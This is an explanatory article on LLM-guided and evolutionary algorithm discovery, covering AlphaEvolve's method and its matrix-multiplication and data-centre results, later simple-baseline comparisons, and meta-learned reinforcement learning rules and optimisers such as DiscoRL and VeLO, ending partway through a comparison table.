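Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, keeps a pool of programs and favours those with better scores. It makes new programs by changing existing ones at random (mutation) and by swapping parts between them (crossover). In 2020, Google researchers used random mutation in AutoML-Zero to evolve whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, and the search rediscovered small neural networks. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that people have to design the mutations for such systems by hand, which is difficult, and that the mutations may miss important features of the problem.

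DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaDev (2023) turned writing an algorithm into a game and used reinforcement learning instead of random changes. In AlphaTensor, each move added one multiplication to a method for multiplying matrices, and shorter methods earned more reward. In AlphaDev, each move added one low-level instruction to a program such as a sorting routine, and the reward depended on correctness and speed. Some of AlphaDev's sorting routines are now in a C++ standard library. Each system learned which moves to prefer by playing its own game, so what it learned was of little use for other tasks.

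FunSearch instead relied on what its LLM already knew about code, and divided its earlier programs into "islands" that evolved separately.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The user provides a working program and puts special comments around the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, while the rest stays fixed. The starting code can be very crude, such as a function that always returns the same number. The user also writes the evaluator, a function called `evaluate` that gives better candidates higher scores.

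AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with some other programs for inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for making changes. The user can add equations, advice or whole research papers.
3. An LLM replies with edits, each of which quotes a passage of the parent's code and gives a replacement. For short programs, the LLM can rewrite everything.
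4. The system applies the edits and runs `evaluate` on the new program, usually with easy tests first so that weak candidates fail cheaply.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt shows an earlier version that was 79.6 per cent accurate and the current one at 86.2 per cent. The LLM suggests a larger network and a different method for adjusting its weights. AlphaEvolve uses two LLMs, a fast one that supplies many ideas and a slower, stronger one that occasionally supplies better ideas. An LLM can also rewrite the instructions in the prompt, which evolve in a separate database.

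If the database kept only the best program, every new candidate would descend from it, and the search might get stuck. AlphaEvolve preserves variety by combining two older methods. It uses islands, as in FunSearch, and MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into groups by some feature, such as length, and keeps the best in each group. A program with a middling score can then survive long enough to lead to a better one.

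Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs in additional ways often improved the score they cared about. They suggest this is because programs that excel on different scores tend to have different structures, so the LLM sees more varied examples.

They also compare AlphaEvolve with FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
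| LLM samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Scores | One | One or several |
| Effect of a better LLM | None | Better results |

A search that needs fewer samples doesn't necessarily use less computing, because it may spend more on each one. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate, which would come to 100,000 hours for a thousand candidates. A million FunSearch candidates at 20 minutes each would take about 330,000 hours. Both totals are upper limits, not measurements. If better proposals mean that a search needs only thousands of candidates, it can use an evaluator that takes hundreds of times as long, such as one that trains a neural network.

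AlphaEvolve can write programs that search for a solution instead of writing the solution directly. Novikov and colleagues used this approach on many of the more than 50 mathematical problems they tried. Each candidate program received the best solution so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Early candidates were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of the problems and beat it on about 20 per cent.

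One practical success was another kind of bin packing. Google's data centres have to assign each computing job to a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one, the rest of the other goes to waste. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that gives each machine a priority for the arriving job. If the job would use a fraction $c$ of the machine's free processor capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, then

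$$\text{priority} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free gets a priority of −3. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free gets about −4.9, because the job would use half its free processors but only an eighth of its free memory. The job goes to the first machine, which has the higher priority and will still have 4 gigabytes free per free processor afterwards.

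Google developed this rule on a simulator with past workloads and tested it on more recent ones that the search hadn't used. It then deployed the rule across its data centres, where it recovers 0.7 per cent of total computing capacity on average. This is stronger evidence than a good score on a collection of test problems, because the measurements came from the machines where the rule is used. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the programs used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

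### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The usual method uses four multiplications for each of the 16 entries in the product, or 64 in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks, and then to each multiplication of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

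The same trick of working with blocks explains why one multiplication matters. If a method needs $r$ multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, we can apply it to matrices whose entries are themselves large blocks. Each time the matrices become four times as wide, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of $r$. Multiplying $n \times n$ matrices then takes a number of steps proportional to

$$n^{\log_4 r}.$$

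The exponent is 3 for $r = 64$, about 2.81 for $r = 49$ and about 2.79 for $r = 48$. For matrices with 4,096 rows, reducing $r$ from 49 to 48 saves about 12 per cent of the multiplications.

To search for such methods, researchers describe matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional array of numbers, or tensor. Number the 16 entries of each matrix, and let $T_{abc}$ be 1 if entry $a$ of the first matrix times entry $b$ of the second is part of entry $c$ of the product. Otherwise $T_{abc}$ is 0. This tensor has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries, of which 64 are 1. A method with $r$ multiplications is a way of writing the tensor as a sum of $r$ terms:

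$$T_{abc} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(a)\, v_i(b)\, w_i(c).$$

For each term, the method adds up entries of the first matrix with weights $u_i$ and entries of the second with weights $v_i$. It multiplies the two sums, which counts as one multiplication, and adds the result to the entries of the product with weights $w_i$. Multiplying by these fixed weights doesn't count, because when the entries are large blocks, it takes very little time compared with multiplying two blocks.

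A computer can check a proposed method by working out the sum for all 4,096 entries. For 48 terms, this takes about 200,000 small products. If every entry matches, the check proves that the method is correct for all 4 × 4 matrices.

Finding the weights is much harder. AlphaEvolve evolved a program to search for them rather than writing them itself. The starting program used a standard technique that begins with random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the difference between the sum and the tensor. The evaluator ran each candidate program from many random starting points. It rounded the weights to whole or half numbers so the check would be exact, and returned two scores: the lowest $r$ the candidate had reached and the fraction of starts that reached it.

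The second score rewards improvements that don't lower the number of multiplications. If two candidates both reach 49 multiplications but one does so three times as often, that one scores higher. Over 15 successive changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise, penalties for weights far from whole or half numbers, and other refinements. The resulting program found a method that needs 48 multiplications and uses complex numbers (which include the square root of −1).

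AlphaTensor had already found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in an arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Some other methods use fewer than 49, but they don't work on blocks. Nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 in 56 years with a method that works on blocks of ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes in all. For 3 × 3 matrices it only matched the record of 23, and nobody knows whether that is the minimum.

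### What happened to the 48 and the 2.79

Within weeks, the complex numbers turned out to be unnecessary. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) gives a version that uses only fractions and works wherever division by 2 is possible. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a version with better numerical accuracy.

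The number of multiplications is a fairly loose proxy for speed here, because a method with fewer multiplications may need more additions. The version of Dumas's method with the fewest operations takes about $7n^{2.79}$ in total. A comparable version of Strassen's method, which Elaye Karstadt and Oded Schwartz published in 2017, takes about $5n^{2.81}$. If both methods keep dividing the matrices down to single numbers, Dumas's method needs fewer operations only for matrices with several billion rows.

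Nobody has found a method with 47 multiplications for ordinary numbers, and small changes to a known method may not be enough to reach one. Agarwal (2026), in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, used computer-assisted proofs to show that any method shorter than one particular 48-term method must differ from it in at least 13 terms. A search that started from this method and replaced up to 12 terms at once would therefore fail, even if a 47-term method exists.

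For very large matrices, mathematicians had already proved a bound lower than 2.79. Over decades, they had shown that the best possible exponent, known as $\omega$, is at most about 2.37. OpenAI then proved that $\omega$ is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, gives a simplified proof that covers every number system in which one can divide, along with a version for the proof checker Lean.

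The proof goes by way of polynomials. Multiplying $(a + bx)$ by $(c + dx)$ seems to take four multiplications, to get $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. But the middle coefficient is

$$ad + bc = (a+b)(c+d) - ac - bd,$$

so three are enough. In general, two polynomials with $m$ coefficients each need essentially $2m - 1$ multiplications. The proof measures how much matrix multiplication can be extracted from this polynomial multiplication. On a suitable scale, the amount is at least $m^{4/3}$, and it can't exceed $(2m-1)^{3/\omega}$. As $m$ grows, both statements can be true only if $4/3 \le 3/\omega$, which means $\omega \le 9/4$.

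A 4 × 4 method would have to use at most 22 multiplications to match this exponent. AlphaEvolve searched among small decompositions, and even a very good search there would have been slow to reach 2.25. OpenAI made much more progress by analyzing the problem with a different kind of tensor. This progress doesn't show which method is fastest for matrices of practical size.

### How much the evolutionary machinery adds

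Novikov and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaEvolve by removing them one at a time on two tasks, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. The kissing number is how many equal balls can touch a central ball without overlapping, and AlphaEvolve had raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when they used only a small LLM, left out the background information, stopped evolving the prompts or let the system change only one function. On both tasks, results also got worse when the LLM received the original program every time instead of earlier candidates.

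These tests show that building on earlier programs helps, but they don't show that a system needs islands, MAP-Elites and similar mechanisms. Finding out whether it does would require comparing it with a much simpler search.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 per problem. Repeated sampling asks an LLM for many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, shows the LLM a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, and asks for another batch. Neither method uses scores to choose what the LLM sees. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six.

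*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) changes repeated sampling only by keeping the best program so far and asking the LLM for, say, 512 independent edits to it. If one of the edited programs scores at least as well, it becomes the new starting point. The table gives the best results on four problems, but the comparison is rough because the budgets and LLMs differed.

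| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Sequential sampling | Hill Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.38092 | 0.3810 | 0.3812 | 0.38090 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | Not tested |

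On the first two problems, the methods' results differ by tiny amounts. Hill Sampling's lead over AlphaEvolve in circle packing is less than 0.005 per cent. AlphaEvolve has a clear lead on the other two, but it probably had a larger budget and more expert advice in its prompts, so its search method may not explain the lead. Hill Sampling wasn't especially efficient. It took about 7,000 LLM samples to find its best circle packing and about 36,000 to find its best minimum-overlap result.

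Beck and colleagues also tried training the LLM during the search. On circle packing, this raised the average score of its programs, but the best score was lower than when they added random noise to the LLM instead of training it. A search needs one exceptional program, but training for a high average can make an LLM's attempts safer and more alike.

In Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, how people set up the problem affected the results more than the choice of search method. One of the nine problems asks for the lowest possible bound in an inequality about functions. AlphaEvolve and all three methods the researchers tested lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve,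 which found the best known circle packing in all three runs with them but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 recorded runs by four of these search systems, including ShinkaEvolve, with five LLMs and 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run lasted 100 rounds, but the final program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the work went into branches that did not lead to the final program. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code that the LLM added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

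The most common kind of edit changed numerical settings. Edits that brought in outside software libraries or changed the program's structure were much rarer but more likely to raise the score. To find out how much of the improvement came from adjusting numbers, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the runs and tuned their settings with a standard optimisation method. With only 24 evaluations per program, this method matched or beat the run's final result on 13 of the 15 programs they compared.

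As with FunSearch's packing rule, an LLM can supply a useful structure but is an inefficient way to choose the numbers. But the tuned programs came from partway through a run, so this doesn't show that tuning the starting program would have been enough.

A breakthrough also depends less on one lucky program than it appears to from the records. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 points where a run had found a new best program and gave an LLM the same prompt ten more times. The LLM almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached about three-quarters of the original score.

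Better ways to direct a search may still help. Leleu and colleagues had an LLM label the ideas in each program, then favoured parents whose ideas were more common among high-scoring programs than among low-scoring ones. This beat choosing parents at random or by score alone, mainly because the search learned which ideas to avoid. Qiu and colleagues let an agent decide when to inspect, edit or test a program. On two route-planning tasks, it found its best program after about 35 evaluations, while older methods used all 500 allowed and did 4 to 7 per cent worse. The agent does more work between evaluations, but Qiu and colleagues report that it processed less text overall.

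### Results on computer systems

The design of computer systems suits this kind of search because speed and cost are easy to measure. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried it on 11 tasks, mostly with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Their evaluators usually ran candidates in a simulator, because a real system takes much longer to run and its code can be too long for an LLM's prompt. Each search took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost at most 20 dollars.

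One task was to rent cloud computers cheaply. Providers sell spare machines at a discount of 60 to 90 per cent but can take them back at any moment, and every interruption delays the job. The best published rule keeps a job on a steady schedule and, if the job falls behind, uses any machine it can get. It can therefore waste time on cheap machines that are soon taken back. OpenEvolve's rule tracks how stable the cheap machines have been lately, and waits if they look unreliable and the deadline allows it. It saved 7 per cent more than the published rule on average, and up to 16.7 per cent more on individual workloads, while meeting every deadline. The search used 30 per cent of the workload records, and the final comparison used the full set.

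The other results varied. OpenEvolve found a way of assigning AI models to processors that was 18.5 per cent cheaper than the published one. It only matched the best known method for moving data between cloud providers, and its method for compressing an AI model made the model's predictions 14.2 per cent worse than the existing method did. Cheng and colleagues report in their text a fivefold speed-up over a company's private program for balancing work between the processors that run a large model, but their summary table lists a twofold speed-up.

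Different students ran these studies with different settings, and Cheng and colleagues regard the results as a lower limit on what such systems can do. They didn't test systematically which parts of the search mattered, so a simpler method might have done as well on some tasks.

The reported times and costs also leave out the few hours to few days that people spent specifying the problem and building the evaluator. In a survey, 31 doctoral students in the field reported spending a little over 40 per cent of their research time designing and evaluating algorithms. OpenEvolve automates those two stages, but people still have to choose the problem, build the simulator and decide which workloads to test.

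## Learning algorithms that are themselves learned

An evaluator can score OpenEvolve's rule for renting cloud computers by running it on old workload records. To score a learning algorithm, however, it has to train a model with the algorithm and then measure how well the model does. Searches for better learning algorithms have found reinforcement learning rules that beat the best human designs on some benchmarks, as well as a very compute-intensive training method whose advantages an independent test could not confirm.

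### Scoring a rule by what it trains

A model's adjustable numbers are its parameters, which we can write together as $\theta$. Training changes them step by step. At each step, an update rule takes in some experience, such as the model's errors on a few examples or its rewards in a game, and returns a change to the parameters:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + U_\eta(\text{experience}_t).$$

The update rule $U$ has adjustable numbers of its own, its meta-parameters $\eta$. There may be only one, such as a learning rate, or hundreds of thousands if the update rule is itself a neural network. After $N$ steps the model gets a score $G(\theta_N)$, and the meta-loop looks for

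$$\eta^* = \arg\max_\eta \; \mathbb{E}\left[G(\theta_N)\right],$$

where the average is over problems and over random starting values of $\theta$. The best update rule is therefore the one whose trained models score highest on average. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use this objective with the total reward that the trained policy collects as the score.

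A very small case shows how much depends on the problems in that average. Suppose $\theta$ is a single number and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, where $a$ varies from problem to problem. The loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, and its slope is $a\theta$. One step of size $\eta$ down the slope changes $\theta$ to

$$\theta - \eta a \theta = (1 - \eta a)\,\theta.$$

If the only meta-train problem has $a = 1$, the best $\eta$ is 1, because a single step then lands exactly on 0. But on a problem with $a = 3$, the same $\eta$ overshoots to $-2\theta$, and the loss becomes four times what it was. If we tune $\eta$ on both problems and add up the losses, we have to minimise

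$$\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2\left[(1-\eta)^2 + 3(1-3\eta)^2\right].$$

The minimum is at $\eta = 5/14$, or about 0.36, and both losses shrink. The table gives the loss remaining after one step, as a percentage of the starting loss.

| How $\eta$ was tuned | Best $\eta$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 3$ | $a = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On $a = 1$ alone | 1 | 0% | 400% | 2,500% |
| On $a = 1$ and $a = 3$, adding losses | 0.36 | 41% | 0.5% | 131% |
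| On $a = 1$ and $a = 3$, adding percentages | 0.40 | 36% | 4% | 196% |

Every version of $\eta$ increases the loss on the meta-test problem in the last column. The results for $a = 1$ and $a = 3$ alone give no indication of this.

The best $\eta$ also depends on the length of training. If the model takes ten steps instead of one, the best $\eta$ is close to 0.5, which halves the size of $\theta$ at every step on both meta-train problems. The total loss after ten steps is roughly 40 times lower than with $\eta = 0.36$. An update rule tuned on short runs can therefore be a poor choice for long ones.

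### Two ways to find a better $\eta$

We can tune one meta-parameter by trying several values, but a neural network with 200,000 of them needs a more systematic method. The most direct one is to calculate how the final loss would respond to a small change in each meta-parameter. Researchers call the result a meta-gradient. In the example, suppose $\theta$ starts at 1 and $\eta$ is 0.2. The slope of the loss with respect to $\eta$ is −0.8 for the problem with $a = 1$ and −3.6 for the one with $a = 3$, or −4.4 in total. Because the total is negative, a small increase in $\eta$ will reduce the loss.

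Over a long run, this calculation has to trace the effect of $\eta$ backwards through every update. That takes a lot of memory, and the numbers can become extremely large or close to zero. Researchers therefore usually stop the calculation after a limited number of updates, which biases the result because it leaves out later effects.

Evolution strategies estimate the slope from final scores alone. If we run the example with $\eta = 0.1$ and again with $\eta = 0.3$, the total losses are 1.14 and 0.26. The difference divided by 0.2 is −4.4, the same slope as before. With many meta-parameters, the method changes all of them at once in random directions and averages the results. This takes many training runs and gives a noisy estimate, but it works even when we can't differentiate through the inner loop.

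*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason for using evolution strategies. A tiny change in the meta-parameters can completely change the course of training, so the slope at a single point may be misleading. Evolution strategies average over many slightly different versions of the rule, which smooths out these jumps.

### Learned Policy Gradient

Most human-designed rules for reinforcement learning rely on a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. They often train it by bootstrapping, which means using a later prediction to correct an earlier one. For example, a driver might expect to be home in 30 minutes, then hit traffic after 10 and expect to need another 40. The driver can then correct the first estimate to 50 minutes without waiting to get home.

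DeepMind researchers including Oh and Hessel tested whether a search could find such ideas. In their method, Learned Policy Gradient, each agent outputs a policy and a list of 30 numbers with no preassigned meaning. (An agent in reinforcement learning is any program that acts in an environment, not necessarily an LLM.) The update rule is a neural network that works backwards through a short stretch of play. At each step, it receives the reward, the probability the agent gave to its chosen action, the agent's 30 numbers before and after the action, and whether the episode has ended. It then returns an adjustment to that probability and a target for the 30 numbers. It doesn't receive the screen or the list of available actions, so it can be used in very different games.

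The 30 numbers are useless at first, because they affect the agent's behaviour only if the update rule learns to use them. Meta-training was unstable without several extra penalties. After meta-training, Oh and colleagues could recover accurate value functions for several time horizons from the 30 numbers, and the rule had also learned to bootstrap.

The meta-train problems were 15 toy environments, mostly small grids where an agent collects objects. On most of them the learned rule beat A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm. On Atari games, which were not used in meta-training, it reached superhuman scores in 14 but was behind A2C overall. Its Atari results improved as the number of toy environments grew. They also benefited greatly from environments where the agent's first action determines a reward that arrives only at the end, so that a rule has to connect an action with a distant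 result. As with $a = 1$ and $a = 3$, the choice of problems greatly affected how well the rule worked elsewhere.

### DiscoRL

Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published a much larger version of this method, called DiscoRL, in *Nature*. They call its update rule a meta-network.

A DiscoRL agent outputs its policy $\pi$ and two sets of predictions with no assigned meaning. One set, $y$, depends on the situation, and the other, $z$, depends on the situation and on a possible action. It also makes two predictions that people did define, including an estimate of the reward each action will lead to. The meta-network takes in a stretch of these outputs along with the rewards and the points where episodes ended. It returns targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$, and the agent changes its parameters to reduce

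$$L(\theta) = D(\hat\pi, \pi) + D(\hat y, y) + D(\hat z, z) + L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $D$ measures how far an output is from its target and $L_{\text{aux}}$ covers the two human-defined predictions.

Suppose an agent gives the action "left" a probability of 0.5 and the meta-network returns a target of 0.7. The agent adjusts itself to choose "left" more often. If this brings in more reward later, the meta-gradient changes the meta-network so that it gives similar targets in similar circumstances. In symbols, with $J$ for the agents' average reward,

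$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla_\eta \theta)(\nabla_\theta J)\right].$$

The first factor is how the meta-network's parameters affect the agent, and the second is how the agent's parameters affect its reward. The average is over a large population of agents that share the same meta-network but learn in separate environments. The meta-network starts out random, so at first it trains the agents no better than chance.

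Oh, Kemaev and colleagues produced two rules, and developed one of them, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article, reports that agents trained with Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than any published human-designed rule. Atari scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores, so a few very high scores can't inflate it. It also leaves out the worst quarter, so a rule could fail completely on a dozen games and still do very well.

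The 13.86 is also a result on meta-train problems, because the new agents played the same games the rule was learned from. The better evidence for Disco57 comes from environments that were not used to learn it. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, it beat the published methods in the comparison. It was competitive on the survival game Crafter. In the dungeon game NetHack, it would have come third in a 2021 contest, without the hand-made subtasks and extra rewards that people often add for that game. In all these tests, the rule stayed fixed while new agents learned each game from scratch.

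For the second rule, Disco103, the researchers added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds, to the meta-training problems. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It matched human players on Crafter, and on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban it came close to MuZero, a strong DeepMind system that plans ahead. Oh and colleagues conclude that training on more environments, and more varied ones, produces better rules. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of computing power, because Disco103 also used almost twice as much computing power. Its meta-training used 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips for 60 hours, against 1,024 cores for 64 hours for Disco57.

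Finding the best version of Disco57 took about 600 million steps of play per game. That equals about three full Atari experiments at 200 million steps per game, and human researchers usually run many more than three to develop a rule. Across all 57 games, though, the total is about 34 billion steps.

The predictions with no assigned meaning mattered. They often spiked shortly before a large reward, and they carried information about how uncertain the agent's choices would soon become. Nobody fully understands what they represent. People still designed much of the system, including the agents, the form of the loss and the meta-training method. The main tests were video games with a fixed list of actions, and agents learned alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the question of how Disco103 would do beside a partner that is also learning.

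### Meta-training on random games

The choice of environments may decide how good a learned rule is, and *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested whether random neural networks could supply those environments. Each environment is a game in which the state is a list of 32 numbers, the player has four actions and an episode lasts 128 steps. A network with random, fixed parameters computes the next state. Half of the reward depends on whether the player chooses the action that a second random network selects, and half on a third network's score for the resulting state.

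Many random games would be useless for meta-training because learning doesn't help the player. Gaspard kept a game only if a standard learning algorithm did better on it than both the best single action and the best repeating sequence of actions. He selected 16 of the games that passed and ran DiscoRL's procedure on them, starting from an untrained meta-network. His agents took 224.8 million steps in total, less than 1 per cent of the experience used to produce Disco57. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because an agent that receives a short list of numbers has less to learn than one that receives images.

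Gaspard then froze the rule and used it to train new agents on 26 games: the 16 meta-train games, four other random games and six designed by people. These agents did better on all 26 games than agents that learned with the untrained meta-network, but on most games they did worse than agents trained with DQN, a well-known human-designed algorithm that DeepMind introduced in the 2010s. The table gives average final scores on the six human-designed games, where higher is better.

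| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Individual agents' scores varied widely around these averages. In Space Invaders, three of the five GREMLIN agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule. Gaspard had the budget for only one run of meta-training, so nobody knows how often the method would work.

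Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six games, even though four of them are Atari games and Disco103's meta-training had included Atari. Gaspard's agents were small, trained for a much shorter time and read the console's memory instead of its screen, which is very different from the conditions Disco103 was developed in. The result therefore doesn't contradict the one in *Nature*, but it suggests that Disco103's advantage depends on the kind of agent as well as the game. GREMLIN beat Disco103 on nine of the 16 random games but lost to it on five of the six human-designed games, so each rule tended to do better on problems like those it came from.

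### VeLO and its critics

Researchers have also tried to learn an optimiser, the part of a learning algorithm that turns the slope of the loss into changes to the parameters. The usual choice in deep learning is Adam, a hand-designed optimiser, or a variant such as AdamW. These methods have a few settings, above all the learning rate, that users must tune for each new problem.

The largest attempt to replace them is VeLO, which a group at Google released in 2022. It applies a tiny neural network to every parameter of the model, and a larger network sets up the tiny ones for each layer. The group meta-trained it with evolution strategies on a huge range of automatically generated tasks, training each model to the end before scoring it. Losses on different tasks have very different scales, so the group rescaled every task's gradient to the same length before averaging, which deals with the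 problem in the last two rows of the step-size table. Meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months, or more than 300 years on one chip.

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each of which takes less than an hour on one chip. It was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them, more than 4 times faster on about half and more than 16 times faster on 14 per cent. It also needed no tuning. It had learned on its own to take smaller steps toward the end of training, as human experts do.

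VeLO's developers reported that it fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs of more than about 200,000 steps, both outside its meta-training. In one test, it was used to train a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning, which its meta-training also didn't include, and the robot learned only to stand still.

Using 4,000 TPU-months to train VeLO makes sense only if it saves many people time on new problems. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* on four larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. They concluded that VeLO needs tuning, doesn't reliably find better solutions than other optimizers and isn't faster.

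The tuning problem comes from the one input VeLO takes from the user, the number of training steps. Rezk and colleagues set this number to match either the full time allowed or 75 per cent of it. VeLO reached the target training loss in time only with the 75 per cent setting when predicting clicks on advertisements, and only with the full setting on a task about molecules.

To compare solutions, Rezk and colleagues ran VeLO against five standard optimisers with default settings on four tasks. VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one, the molecular task, and on ImageNet its training loss was more than twice Adam's. Four tasks are a small sample, but the comparison should have favoured VeLO because the other optimisers were not tuned. The researchers suspect that the 83 original tasks were too similar to the meta-training tasks, and they point out that on MLCommons tasks the original study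 had compared VeLO only with Adam.

Later results are mixed. *PyLO* (2025) reports that VeLO was competitive with a well-scheduled Adam in runs of 150,000 steps. Another learned optimiser, μLO, went wrong early in the same test, probably because its meta-training had used much shorter runs. *Celo2* (2026) describes an optimiser that beats VeLO on large tasks, including a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, after orders of magnitude less meta-training. This suggests that VeLO's design limited it at least as much as its meta-training budget did.

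In July 2026, *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* presented an improved version of Celo2 that beat a well-tuned AdamW on every task in its tests. But Muon, a newer human-designed optimiser, still had the lowest loss on the 1.3-billion-parameter language model. In October 2026, *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* presented an optimiser that worked for 100,000 steps on unfamiliar language tasks after meta-training on runs of only 160 steps. If this result holds up, optimisers may no longer need meta-training on long runs to work on them. The developers of these optimisers ran the tests themselves, as VeLO's developers did in 2022, so it is too early to say that learned optimisers have overtaken human-designed ones.

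### Networks, formulas and suggestions from an LLM

DiscoRL and VeLO are both neural networks, which are hard to understand and correct. One alternative is distillation, where a simpler or smaller program, such as another network or a formula, learns to imitate a finished rule. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Chris Lu and colleagues meta-learned a neural network to replace part of PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, then studied its behaviour and wrote a formula that does much the same thing. Another alternative is to have an LLM write candidate rules as code, look at their scores and suggest more, much as AlphaEvolve does.

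Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared these methods directly. They left out direct evolution of formulas because it needs too many candidates. A search that found the optimiser Lion, for instance, tested 30,000 in one run, and each test in reinforcement learning requires an expensive simulation. That left five methods:

- a neural network trained by evolution strategies or, for Learned Policy Gradient, by meta-gradients
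- a copy of that network with the same size
- a smaller copy, with layers half as wide
- a formula fitted to the network's outputs by an evolutionary search
- code from the LLM o3-mini, which started from a human-designed algorithm

They applied these methods to several parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm. In most cases the meta-train problems were either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games. The meta-test problems included other simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and a simplified version of Minecraft. The table shows which method did best for four of these parts. OPEN is a learned optimiser whose many inputs describe common difficulties in reinforcement learning, such as parts of a network that have stopped responding.

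| Part of the algorithm | Inputs | Best on meta-train problems | Best on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for large policy changes | 7 | Trained network and its copies | LLM |
| Simple optimiser | 8 | LLM | LLM |
| OPEN, without memory | 20 | Trained network and same-size copy | Trained network and same-size copy |
| OPEN, with memory | 20 | Trained network | LLM |

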